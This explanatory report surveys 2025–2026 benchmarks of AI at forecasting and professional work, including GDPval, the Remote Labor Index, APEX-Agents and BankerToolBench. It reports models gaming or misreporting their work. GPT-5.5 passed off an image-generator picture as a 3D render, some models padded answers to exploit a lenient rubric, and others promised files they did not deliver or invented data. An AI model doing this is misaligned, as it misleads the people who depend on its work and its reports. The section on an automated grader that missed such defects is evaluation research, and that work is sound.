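| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 59.8% |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. Its p-value of 0.935 implies that the data are still compatible with a true gap of about six points in either direction, though that is much less than the Pros' lead in the first half of 2025.

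Individually, the best human forecasters are still ahead of the bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. But the Pro and bot teams were almost level, probably because combining forecasts helps the bots more. The Pros had already read one another's arguments, so averaging their forecasts improved accuracy less.

The Metaculus Cup, an open competition on the same site, shows a similar pattern. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

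### How a forecasting system works

The simplest bots that Metaculus runs are short programs built around an ordinary language model. Each one searches the internet for news and gives the model a summary, along with a prompt of about 30 lines. Before naming a probability, the model must write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could turn out to be no, and one way it could be yes. The prompt also advises the model to give extra weight to the status quo, which is sensible because 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring resolved to no. The program repeats the forecast five times and combines the results.

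Stronger systems do more at each step. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, writes search queries for each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model checks their reasoning before producing the final forecast. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, ran several search services in parallel and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question.

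This extra machinery has become more valuable as models have improved. The best simple bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Letting the model reason for longer also helped. Metaculus compared eight pairs of bots that differed in how much they reasoned, and the one that reasoned more won every time. Changing the search provider made no clear difference.

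Averaging forecasts helps when forecasters make different mistakes. In Metaculus's spring results, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots mostly scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for a team of the best ten.

The last step is recalibration. If events that a system rates at 70% have happened 78% of the time, its forecasts are too close to 50%, and the builder can correct them. One method converts the probability to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and raises the odds to a power. A probability of 70% gives odds of 2.33, and raising these to the power 1.5 gives 3.56, which is a probability of 78%. For an overconfident system, the power should be below 1. The correction requires a record of many similar forecasts, which a company making an unusual decision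 will not have.

### How much comes from market prices

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the market's price from about ten days before their forecasts are due. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much the price is worth. The institute runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without it. These are typical Brier Index scores as of August:

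| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The market price accounted for about nine tenths of the basic models' improvement over answering 50% every time, and they would have done even better by copying it exactly. But these models had no access to news, so the price was their only recent information. A system that can search would lose less accuracy without the price.

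Copying the market prices would also have achieved about four fifths of Cassi's improvement over forecasting 50%, and a slightly larger share of the superforecasters' improvement. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." This doesn't prove that Cassi's system copies, because anyone who weighs the same evidence well will often arrive near the market price. Dominus does not claim to know how the system reaches its answers.

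Very few forecasters add any information beyond the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they saw. After correction for the number of tests, none scored significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have scored significantly better if tested alone. Testing them alone is reasonable because others had singled them out before Dominus ran the analysis.

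The *Financial Times* compared forecasts of US interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and its written reasoning for one meeting described relying heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment emphasises the forecasts for September 2025, when its superforecasters put a rate cut at 100%, the market in the low 90s and the AI just below 90%. Rates were cut, but the difference in Brier score between a 100% and an 89% forecast is only 0.012, so one such success is weak evidence of greater skill.

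Betting profits would be better evidence, since copying the market price earns nothing. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a start-up founder who said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Alexander believes the claim, but founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it at conferences, so such stories are weak evidence of how often AI beats the market.

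Most of a company's questions, such as whether a supplier's warehouse will open by March, have no market price. The dataset questions don't have one either, and 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on them in the institute's preliminary results in July 2026. But those questions come with long public records, while the best evidence about the warehouse may be a remark from the site foreman.

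### From a forecast to a decision

In all these tests, someone else writes the question and defines exactly what counts as a yes, whereas a manager first has to notice that the warehouse matters. Good Judgment collects its questions from decision-makers for this reason, and considers ForecastBench's questions unlike those its clients bring. Cassi's system generates smaller questions of its own, but only to answer the one it receives.

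The questions also have to resolve soon enough to score. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within about five months. A decision to build a factory depends on demand many years ahead, and neither benchmark yet provides much evidence about forecasts that far ahead.

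Companies mostly want to know what will happen if they act, such as whether sales will grow if they cut prices. Forecasters call these conditional questions. About a year before Alexander's November article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a benchmark to measure the difference.

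Even a perfect answer to the conditional question can mislead. Suppose weak and strong years are equally common, and a firm cuts prices in 80% of weak years but only 20% of strong ones. Without a cut, sales fall 5% in a weak year and grow 6% in a strong one. A cut adds three percentage points to growth either way. Average growth is 0.2% in years with a cut and 3.8% in years without. A manager given an accurate forecast of those averages could wrongly conclude that price cuts hurt sales.

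The remedy is to compare years with the same level of demand, and likewise for anything else that affects both the decision and the result. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations to forecast, which is far too many for a person but feasible for an AI system. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works. Since nobody can rerun a real year, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. Success there would show that a system can separate cause from coincidence in a game with fixed rules, which is easier than doing so in a market.

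After forecasting, someone must still weigh the outcomes, which Agrawal and colleagues call judgement. The Brier score doesn't account for this step. In their example, a bank should refuse any card payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud. If a payment is honest, a forecast of 12% scores 0.014 and a forecast of 8% scores 0.006. The difference would hardly show on a leaderboard, but the bank would refuse the payment at 12% and accept it at 8%.

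## Finished work compared with a professional's: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Most professional work ends in something like a contract, a budget or a set of drawings, which can't be checked against a known correct answer as a diagnosis or a forecast eventually can. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 therefore have people compare the AI's finished work with a professional's. On GDPval, which OpenAI built, the best model of the time equalled or beat the professional in nearly half of the tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best agent equalled or beat the professional in 2.5% of projects.

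Scores on both have risen steeply since then, but the gap remains. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Quoting only one of these scores gives a misleading picture of what the model can do at work.

### How GDPval works

OpenAI announced GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product (GDP), in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). To choose the work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. The resulting 44 occupations range from lawyers, financial managers and software developers to concierges and order clerks.

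Experts in each occupation wrote 30 tasks based on their own work, 1,320 in all. OpenAI required the experts to have at least four years of experience, and they averaged 14. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the work that a professional delivered. Each went through about five rounds of human review. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, but half take four hours or less.

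In one example, from Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' conference summary of *GDPval* (2026), the AI acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lends houses to members who are still buying or building their own. The AI receives some screenshots and a list of steps for booking these houses, and must turn them into a clear, well-designed PDF for the rest of the concierge team.

OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks and uses these for grading. An expert from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes over an hour. In the 2025 study, each model did each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from an AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote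 in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Experts often disagreed about which work was better. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the professional's. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Pairs of experts averaged 0.71, while two people tossing coins would average 0.5, so one verdict is weak evidence about a task. Over 2,000 comparisons, most random disagreement cancels out, but the results would still reflect any bias that most graders share, such as a liking for attractive layouts.

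Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because choosing between two reports of about equal quality is partly a matter of taste. The experts did agree more often when the AI's work was weak.

### From nearly half to 85%

In 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Later models have done much better:

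| Reported | Model | Wins or ties against the professional |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The February figure comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. It also separates wins from ties, which matters for interpreting all these numbers. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. Two equally good workers who tied that often would each win 43%, and so score 57% on wins and ties together. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1 was probably somewhat worse than the professionals, and GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly better on these tasks.

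The April figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which does not specify whether human experts did the grading. OpenAI also has an automated grader, which agreed with human experts at a rate of 0.66, compared with 0.71 between two humans. It agreed with them less when it marked strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models often favour their own answers. If OpenAI used the automated grader in April, GPT-5.5's lead over its rivals is less certain than it looks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a stronger model, leaves GDPval out of its results tables.

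A few tasks have also become easier because they assume a date that has now passed. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% do. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come, but a model with web access can now look up what happened. These tasks are too few to explain the rise from 48% to 85%.

### What the losing work was like

Many of GPT-5's failures in 2025 were in formatting and had little to do with judgement. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then used a long prompt to tell the model to convert each page to an image, look at it and fix what was wrong. The black squares disappeared, and the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%. Graders preferred the model's work about 5 percentage points more often.

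Claude, Grok and Google's Gemini most often lost because they did not fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised files they did not supply, or ignored the data in the reference files. All the models sometimes invented data or made arithmetic mistakes.

To find out how serious the failures were, Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a sample of the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert preferred GPT-5's work. The most common verdict was that the work was usable but not as good as the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic category, which made up about 3% of all ratings, covers failures such as insulting a customer, giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

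GPT-5 lost at most about 60% of its comparisons, so a little under 2% of all its work would have been catastrophic. A manager who delegated 50 such tasks a month would get about one catastrophic result. No one rated the professionals' losing work in the same way, so it is unclear how much worse this is than the human rate. OpenAI's April announcement doesn't give these ratings for GPT-5.5. A model that wins or ties 85% of the time could still be a bad replacement for a senior professional if its worst mistakes are much worse than theirs.

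### Artificial Analysis's version

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA. It uses the 220 public tasks but leaves out the professionals' work. An AI judge compares the output of two models at a time, and Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. According to Brand and Burnham, the judge in February 2026 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

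In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a second version of the test. In September, it placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra was stronger on most other tests. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judge would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra may have stopped too soon, as it averaged 24 turns per task (a turn is one round of thinking and using tools), compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

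These ratings are useful for choosing between models, but they cannot show whether any model is as good as a professional. The ratings would be the same whether every model were better than the professionals or every model were worse.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its projects mainly from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The researchers bought past work from freelancers and kept 240 projects after checking and cleaning them. Each has a brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, and half took 11.5 hours or less.

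One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. Others wanted a browser game in which players merge falling objects and an interactive map of happiness scores around the world.

Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide, by majority, whether the AI's is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they had ordered. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried rubrics, but AI work could meet every item and still look unprofessional. They also told evaluators to be as forgiving of the AI as the original client had been of the freelancer, so the AI's work could have small flaws if the freelancer's did.

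The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, much more often than in GDPval, but agreement was easy because nearly all the AI work failed. If each evaluator had passed a random 3% of projects, any two of them would still have agreed on 94%. The checks that followed are stronger evidence of reliability. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every project that had passed, then checked 50 random comparisons and found no work that evaluators had wrongly failed. They expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and its flaws become harder to see.

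The best agent in October 2025, Butterfly Effect's Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 out of 240 projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. In about 400 evaluations, 46% of the AI work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files (some had more than one problem). One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one picture to the next. The successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, advertisements, written reports and data charts for the web.

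### The rise to 15.8%

By July 2026, the best rate on the Remote Labor Index had reached 15.8%, or about 38 projects, up from a previous record of 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the 15.8% figure for Claude Fable 5, along with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Early that month, Clark (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in *Import AI 464*, a difference of less than one project, but the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also shows 15.8%.

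As the models changed, the agents also got more time and better tools. The first agents usually had an hour per project and little of the software a designer would use. In 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours, a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. Some of these improvements were already in place when Claude Opus 4.5 scored just under 4%, according to Brand and Burnham, so more time and better software did not raise scores much by themselves.

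The new scaffold also includes a second agent, the critic, which reviews the first agent's work as a demanding client would. It opens the files, takes screenshots, compares everything with the brief and lists what is wrong. The first agent then revises, and the two repeat this until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. The loop improved results, but the Center did not separately report by how much.

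Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both had this loop, so the difference between 15.8% and 8.3% probably comes mostly from the model. Fable 5 had a larger budget, though, because the same amount of text costs more with it. The July results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both available by September, so the best current systems may well do better.

Even Fable 5 failed at about five out of six projects. Its engagement ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded. The Center shows three of Fable 5's projects (the ring, the tree-care advertisement and a redesigned flat) and judges that a client would not accept any of them as finished.

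### The faked render and the automated grader

For the flat, the client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic renders of the new bathroom. A render is a picture that software computes from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, but it had made this with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface materials.

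A render is supposed to show what the bathroom will look like if a builder follows the model, but this one showed a room that was not in the plans, and the critic agent apparently missed the mismatch. The picture alone might please a client at first, but anyone who asked for the same room from another angle would have discovered the problem.

The Center for AI Safety ran into the same difficulty when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI. It built an automated grader that opens both pieces of work in the appropriate programs, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. It set the grader's threshold using four older models, so that the grader passed about the same share of their work as the humans had, roughly 3%. Then it applied the grader to two newer models:

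| Model | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by the automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The grader overstated GPT-5.5's acceptance rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. Out of 240 projects, the grader would have accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's, while human evaluators accepted 15, so at least 28 clients would have received work they should have rejected.

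The Center says this is because grading this work properly requires the same skills as doing it. To spot the fake bathroom, a grader has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry, and current agents are still weak at operating such software. How the Center set the threshold probably made the problem worse. Older models often failed in obvious ways, with empty files or videos that were far too short, so a grader could match the human pass rate without noticing subtler defects. Newer models avoid the obvious failures, and the grader misses the subtler defects that remain.

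The grader did rank the models in nearly the same order as the humans, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. It could therefore show which of two models is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. This is a serious limitation for a company that wants one AI to do the work and another to approve it. If both have the same weaknesses, the second will tend to miss the mistakes that the first is most likely to make.

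### Why the two tests disagree

The professionals' experience does not explain the gap, because AI came closer to matching the more experienced group. The GDPval experts averaged 14 years in their occupations. The Remote Labor Index freelancers averaged 2,341 paid hours on Upwork, little more than a year of full-time work, though many will also have worked elsewhere.

A better explanation is that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks consist of research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index is mostly video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and they excluded most legal work for privacy reasons. The automation rate would be higher if the index included writing in proportion to its share of the freelance market.

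File formats are part of the same problem. A typical GDPval task ends in one document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which a model can produce by writing code. A freelance project may call for a layered design file, an animation and a 3D model that opens in an architect's software. Brand and Burnham note that programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360 do not run on the agents' Linux computers. The agents have to use less capable free alternatives, so some of their failures may be due more to the tools than to the models.

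Projects in the index can also have many parts. One interior design project includes three designs for a bathroom with at least three views of each, sheets showing the materials, the 3D source files, six furniture layouts, and separate plans for the lighting, electrics, floor and toilet. A client who receives nine good parts and one unusable one will probably send the whole project back. If an agent does each of ten parts acceptably 85% of the time, and the failures are independent, it completes the whole project only about 20% of the time. An agent could therefore do well on short tasks with a single output and badly on long projects made of similar pieces.

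Task length alone is an unreliable guide to how well AI will do. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the automation rate is about the same for long projects as for short ones, or slightly higher. The Center for AI Safety explains this by noting that agents still can't write down the notes of a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly, but can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

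The two tests also differ in how much their requests specify. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's requests as well specified, and the requests often explain where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. The brief for the tree-care advertisement sets the length, style and topics but leaves the drawing, movement and timing of every scene to the animator. This difference is smaller than the others, because in both tests the worker receives all the necessary files and very little that is irrelevant.

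### What someone has already decided

Brand and Burnham consider both benchmarks useful but conclude that the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs. In each task, the AI receives one set of instructions and hands in one set of results. Neither benchmark includes situations in which an employee has to ask what the boss really wants, hears halfway through that the budget has changed, or needs to know that the company never offers a certain client a discount. If models reached the top of both benchmarks, Brand and Burnham would expect other jobs to change much as programming has, where people now spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

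In a GDPval-style version of the manufacturer's choice between two suppliers, the model would be given the delivery records and both quotes and would write a two-page memo on the costs. GPT-5.5 could very likely write a good one, which takes professional skill. But the person who wrote the request would already have noticed the problem, found the files and reduced the options to two, and someone would still have to decide, after reading the memo, how much the customers' trust is worth.

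Some GDPval tasks require more judgement than that. A law firm partner who worked on the benchmark said that the legal tasks, like real cases, had ambiguous facts and business aims that competed with the legal ones. A government expert described tasks that required "nuanced decision-making". When such a task calls for a recommendation, an experienced grader can mark down a foolish one, so high win rates are some evidence that the models' recommendations look sensible to people in the field. They are much weaker evidence that the recommendations would work, because nobody carries them out.

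Patwardhan and colleagues tested what happens when requests give less guidance. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. Senior professionals often get requests like these, and working out what the client needs is a large part of what their clients pay for. However, the experiment used a model from 2025. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as better at handling unclear requests, but it did not report repeating this test in either announcement.

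The work in the Remote Labor Index requires a different kind of judgement. A designer has to decide when a ring looks right, which of six furniture layouts to recommend, and whether the work is good enough to send. Agents' need for a critic shows that they are weak at the last of these. The index lacks decisions about the direction of a business, partly by design. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose quality takes time to show, such as improving a website's position in search results. This removed recruiting, project management, digital marketing and brand strategy. The exclusions make sense for a test that has to be scored immediately, but they cover many of the decisions people have in mind when they predict that AI will run companies.

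The work in AA-Briefcase, a newer test from Artificial Analysis, is less tidy. Its projects would take several weeks and consist of many linked tasks, with thousands of source files to search. GPT-6 Astra rated about 90 Elo points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, with better analysis but worse presentation. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern in 2025, when it was accurate but bad formatting made it lose comparisons that its content might have won. The gain in analysis suggests that models are still improving at the harder part of such work. As with GDPval-AA, though, the Elo ratings compare models only with one another.

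## Banking, consulting and law: analysts' tasks and judges' decisions

GDPval gives a model the files it needs and little else. A new employee at a bank, consultancy or law firm usually starts with a shared drive full of documents and an email from a manager who assumes everyone knows how the firm does things. Several benchmarks from 2026 recreate those conditions. AI agents have improved at them very quickly, but firms give most of these tasks to junior staff. There is much less evidence about senior decisions. Some of the most direct comes from two experiments in which language models decided the same cases as US federal judges.

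### APEX-Agents

Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data to AI developers, released the benchmark APEX-Agents in January 2026. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how 256 professionals with a median of 11 years' experience built the benchmark. Teams took on roles such as partner and associate and spent five to ten days on a realistic project, with one person playing the client. In one project, consultants planned a wellness company's expansion into new countries. The emails, spreadsheets and slides each team produced became the agent's working environment. The 33 project folders contain an average of 166 files each.

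The professionals also wrote 480 tasks, 160 each for investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent receives a short request and has to find the relevant files itself. It can use email, a calendar, spreadsheets and code, but it can't search the web or ask anyone for clarification. Other experts tried 96 of the tasks and took an average of about 1.4 hours per task.

Each task has a rubric with about four requirements, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. An AI model marks the work, and it agreed with human experts on 98.5% of marks in a check of 747. It was much more reliable than the automated grader on the Remote Labor Index, probably because the rubrics' requirements name specific figures or conclusions.

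### One task from brief to mark

Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* gives an example from maritime law. After an incident involving the ship M/V Red Room, a lawyer wants to know the maximum liability of each of two companies, Star Tankers International and Cooper/Jeffries Energy Corporation, under the US Oil Pollution Act. The agent must calculate both figures, determine which is greater, and write a memo.

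The task requires a summary of the claim, the relevant legal authority, and a survey of the ship's hull and machinery. The Act normally caps liability based on the type and size of the ship. The expected figure for Star Tankers is $56,709,300, which is exactly 29,847 gross tons multiplied by $1,900, the rate per ton Congress set for larger double-hulled tankers in 2006. The agent therefore probably has to find the tonnage in one document and the rate in another, then multiply them.

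The rubric requires the correct figure for each company and the conclusion that the two are equal. The request to identify the company with the greater liability is therefore slightly misleading. A memo that gives the right figure for Star Tankers but too low a figure for Cooper/Jeffries, and concludes that Star Tankers has the greater liability, would meet one of the three requirements. It would earn a third of the partial credit but fail the task.

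OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 73.4% of the law tasks and met 88.9% of the requirements on average. Many of its failed answers were therefore partly right. A supervising lawyer may find it harder to spot a mistake in a mostly correct memo than in an obviously poor one.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

In January, the best model overall was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which passed 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt. When Vidgen and colleagues ran each task eight times, the model passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once, but only 13.4% all eight times.

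The AI passed about 13% of the tasks reliably, never passed 63%, and passed the remaining 23% a little under half the time. If it had had a 24% chance of passing every task, it would have passed about 89% of them at least once in eight attempts and almost none all eight times.

Repeated attempts help when the user can easily recognise a right answer, as a programmer can by running tests. A banker with eight different valuations of the same company has to work out which is correct, and might have done better to value it from scratch. For work that nobody will check, the share of tasks that an agent passes every time is the more useful figure.

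### The scores since January

The table compares the best scores in January and late November 2026, from Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* and *APEX Benchmarks*. All scores are pass rates on a single attempt.

| Field | January, original version | November, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 27.3% (GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) | 86.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Management consulting | 22.7% (GPT-5.2) | 95.3% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
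| Corporate law | 25.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 76.7% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| All tasks | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 84.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

These figures overstate the progress, because Mercor changed the benchmark in September. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that some models had raised their scores by giving several answers at once. A model might value a company using both the mean and the median of some figures, and the old rubric checked only whether the right number appeared somewhere. A banker normally has to pick one answer, so the new version gives no credit for a hedged one. Bennett and colleagues also cut the benchmark to 240 tasks and added missing information to the files, so that each task has a single correct answer.

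Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored much higher after these changes. It led the original version in July with 43.5%, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. On the revised version, it passed 70.0% of the law tasks and, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*, 66.6% of the banking tasks. The model was the same, so most of that difference must come from the new tasks, marking and software.

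Scores still rose quickly within each version, which is better evidence of progress. The best score on the original version rose from 24.0% to 43.5% between January and July. On the revised version, it rose from 68.6% in September to 84.2% in November. Early in the year, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had expected success rates closer to 50% by the end of 2026, according to Briefly's *AI agents failed at real-world consulting tasks*. Even on the original version, which was harder, the best score was most of the way to 50% by July.

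Consistency was still a weakness in September. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, passing 56.3% of tasks in all four runs. One reason is that agents don't always look for the firm's own conventions, such as whether the team uses the mean or the median, which an old email may settle. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the emails and chats in 93.1% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, even though its instructions said that the files might contain such information, and its results improved considerably when it did search. Noticing that information is missing and looking for it is a modest form of judgement, which GPT-5.6 Sol mostly failed to exercise.

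### BankerToolBench

Some bankers thought the banking tasks in APEX-Agents were too simple. In the original version, the tasks took 1.36 hours on average and usually had fewer than three requirements, and only 17% of them required a file. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), developed with 502 current and former investment bankers, is closer to the real job. Its 100 tasks took bankers five hours on average and up to 21. The agent receives a request from a senior banker, along with company documents and access to market data, and often has to deliver several files that agree with one another. The rubric for each task has 150 requirements on average, weighted from 1 (nice to have) to 10 (critical).

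Lau and colleagues tested nine models in spring 2026. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the requirements. Bankers rated a sample of the models' work from 1 (unusable) to 5 (ready to send to their boss), and gave none of it a 5. Lau and colleagues chose the pass mark that best matched ratings of 4 or 5, so a pass means the work needs light edits at most. GPT-5.4 reached that mark on 16% of the tasks, and did so in all three runs on 13%. But more than half of the bankers would use the work as a starting point, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready for client*.

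Some of the errors were basic. In a merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75 million of cost savings to revenue when it should have subtracted them from expenses. Both treatments give the same profit before tax, so someone who checked only the profit could miss the mistake. A buyer who valued the company at three times its revenue would overvalue it by $225 million. In another case, a company's revenue was $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. Claude Opus 4.6 produced attractive spreadsheets but typed in most of the key numbers where a banker would have used formulas. If the client asked what would happen with slower growth, somebody would have to rebuild the spreadsheet.

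Much stronger models have come out since then. LLM Stats' *BankerToolBench* lists a score of 76.1% for the Chinese model MiniMax M3. If the marking was the same, that model met about three quarters of the weighted requirements, well above GPT-5.4's result. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.7% on Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), a separate test of building financial models. The spring results are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do in December. However, Lau and colleagues warn that even work scoring above 95% may not be ready for a client.

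A score below 100% does not show that the AI's work is worse than a professional's. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used AI graders to compare documents by finance professionals with documents by three AI systems. The professionals' documents ranked first but averaged 73.7 out of 100, and the AI systems averaged about 70. With 20 tasks, the difference was within the margin of error. BankerToolBench would be easier to interpret if Lau and colleagues had also published scores for the bankers' own work.

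### Harvey LAB and GDPx

The best law scores are much lower when the agent has to produce a finished document. Harvey LAB, from the legal AI company Harvey, has 1,749 tasks in 24 practice areas. According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, the agent must search a client's whole file, decide what is relevant and deliver the finished work, such as a memo or a contract. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.4%, but it passes 76.7% of the law tasks in APEX-Agents.

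Part of this gap may come from the marking, since in both tests an agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement. An agent that meets each requirement 97% of the time, independently, would pass 89% of tasks with four requirements but only 30% of tasks with forty. Some of Harvey LAB's failed documents may therefore need only small corrections.

Scores are lower still on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in early November 2026. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. One specialist company supplied the finance tasks and another the legal ones. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12% overall, and almost every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026).

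Kan and colleagues aimed to find tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, so that the benchmark would remain useful as models improved. Suppose a bank similarly asked job candidates only questions that last year's best candidates got wrong. If nearly everyone scored zero, the bank would learn that its questions were hard, but not whether the candidates could do ordinary work.

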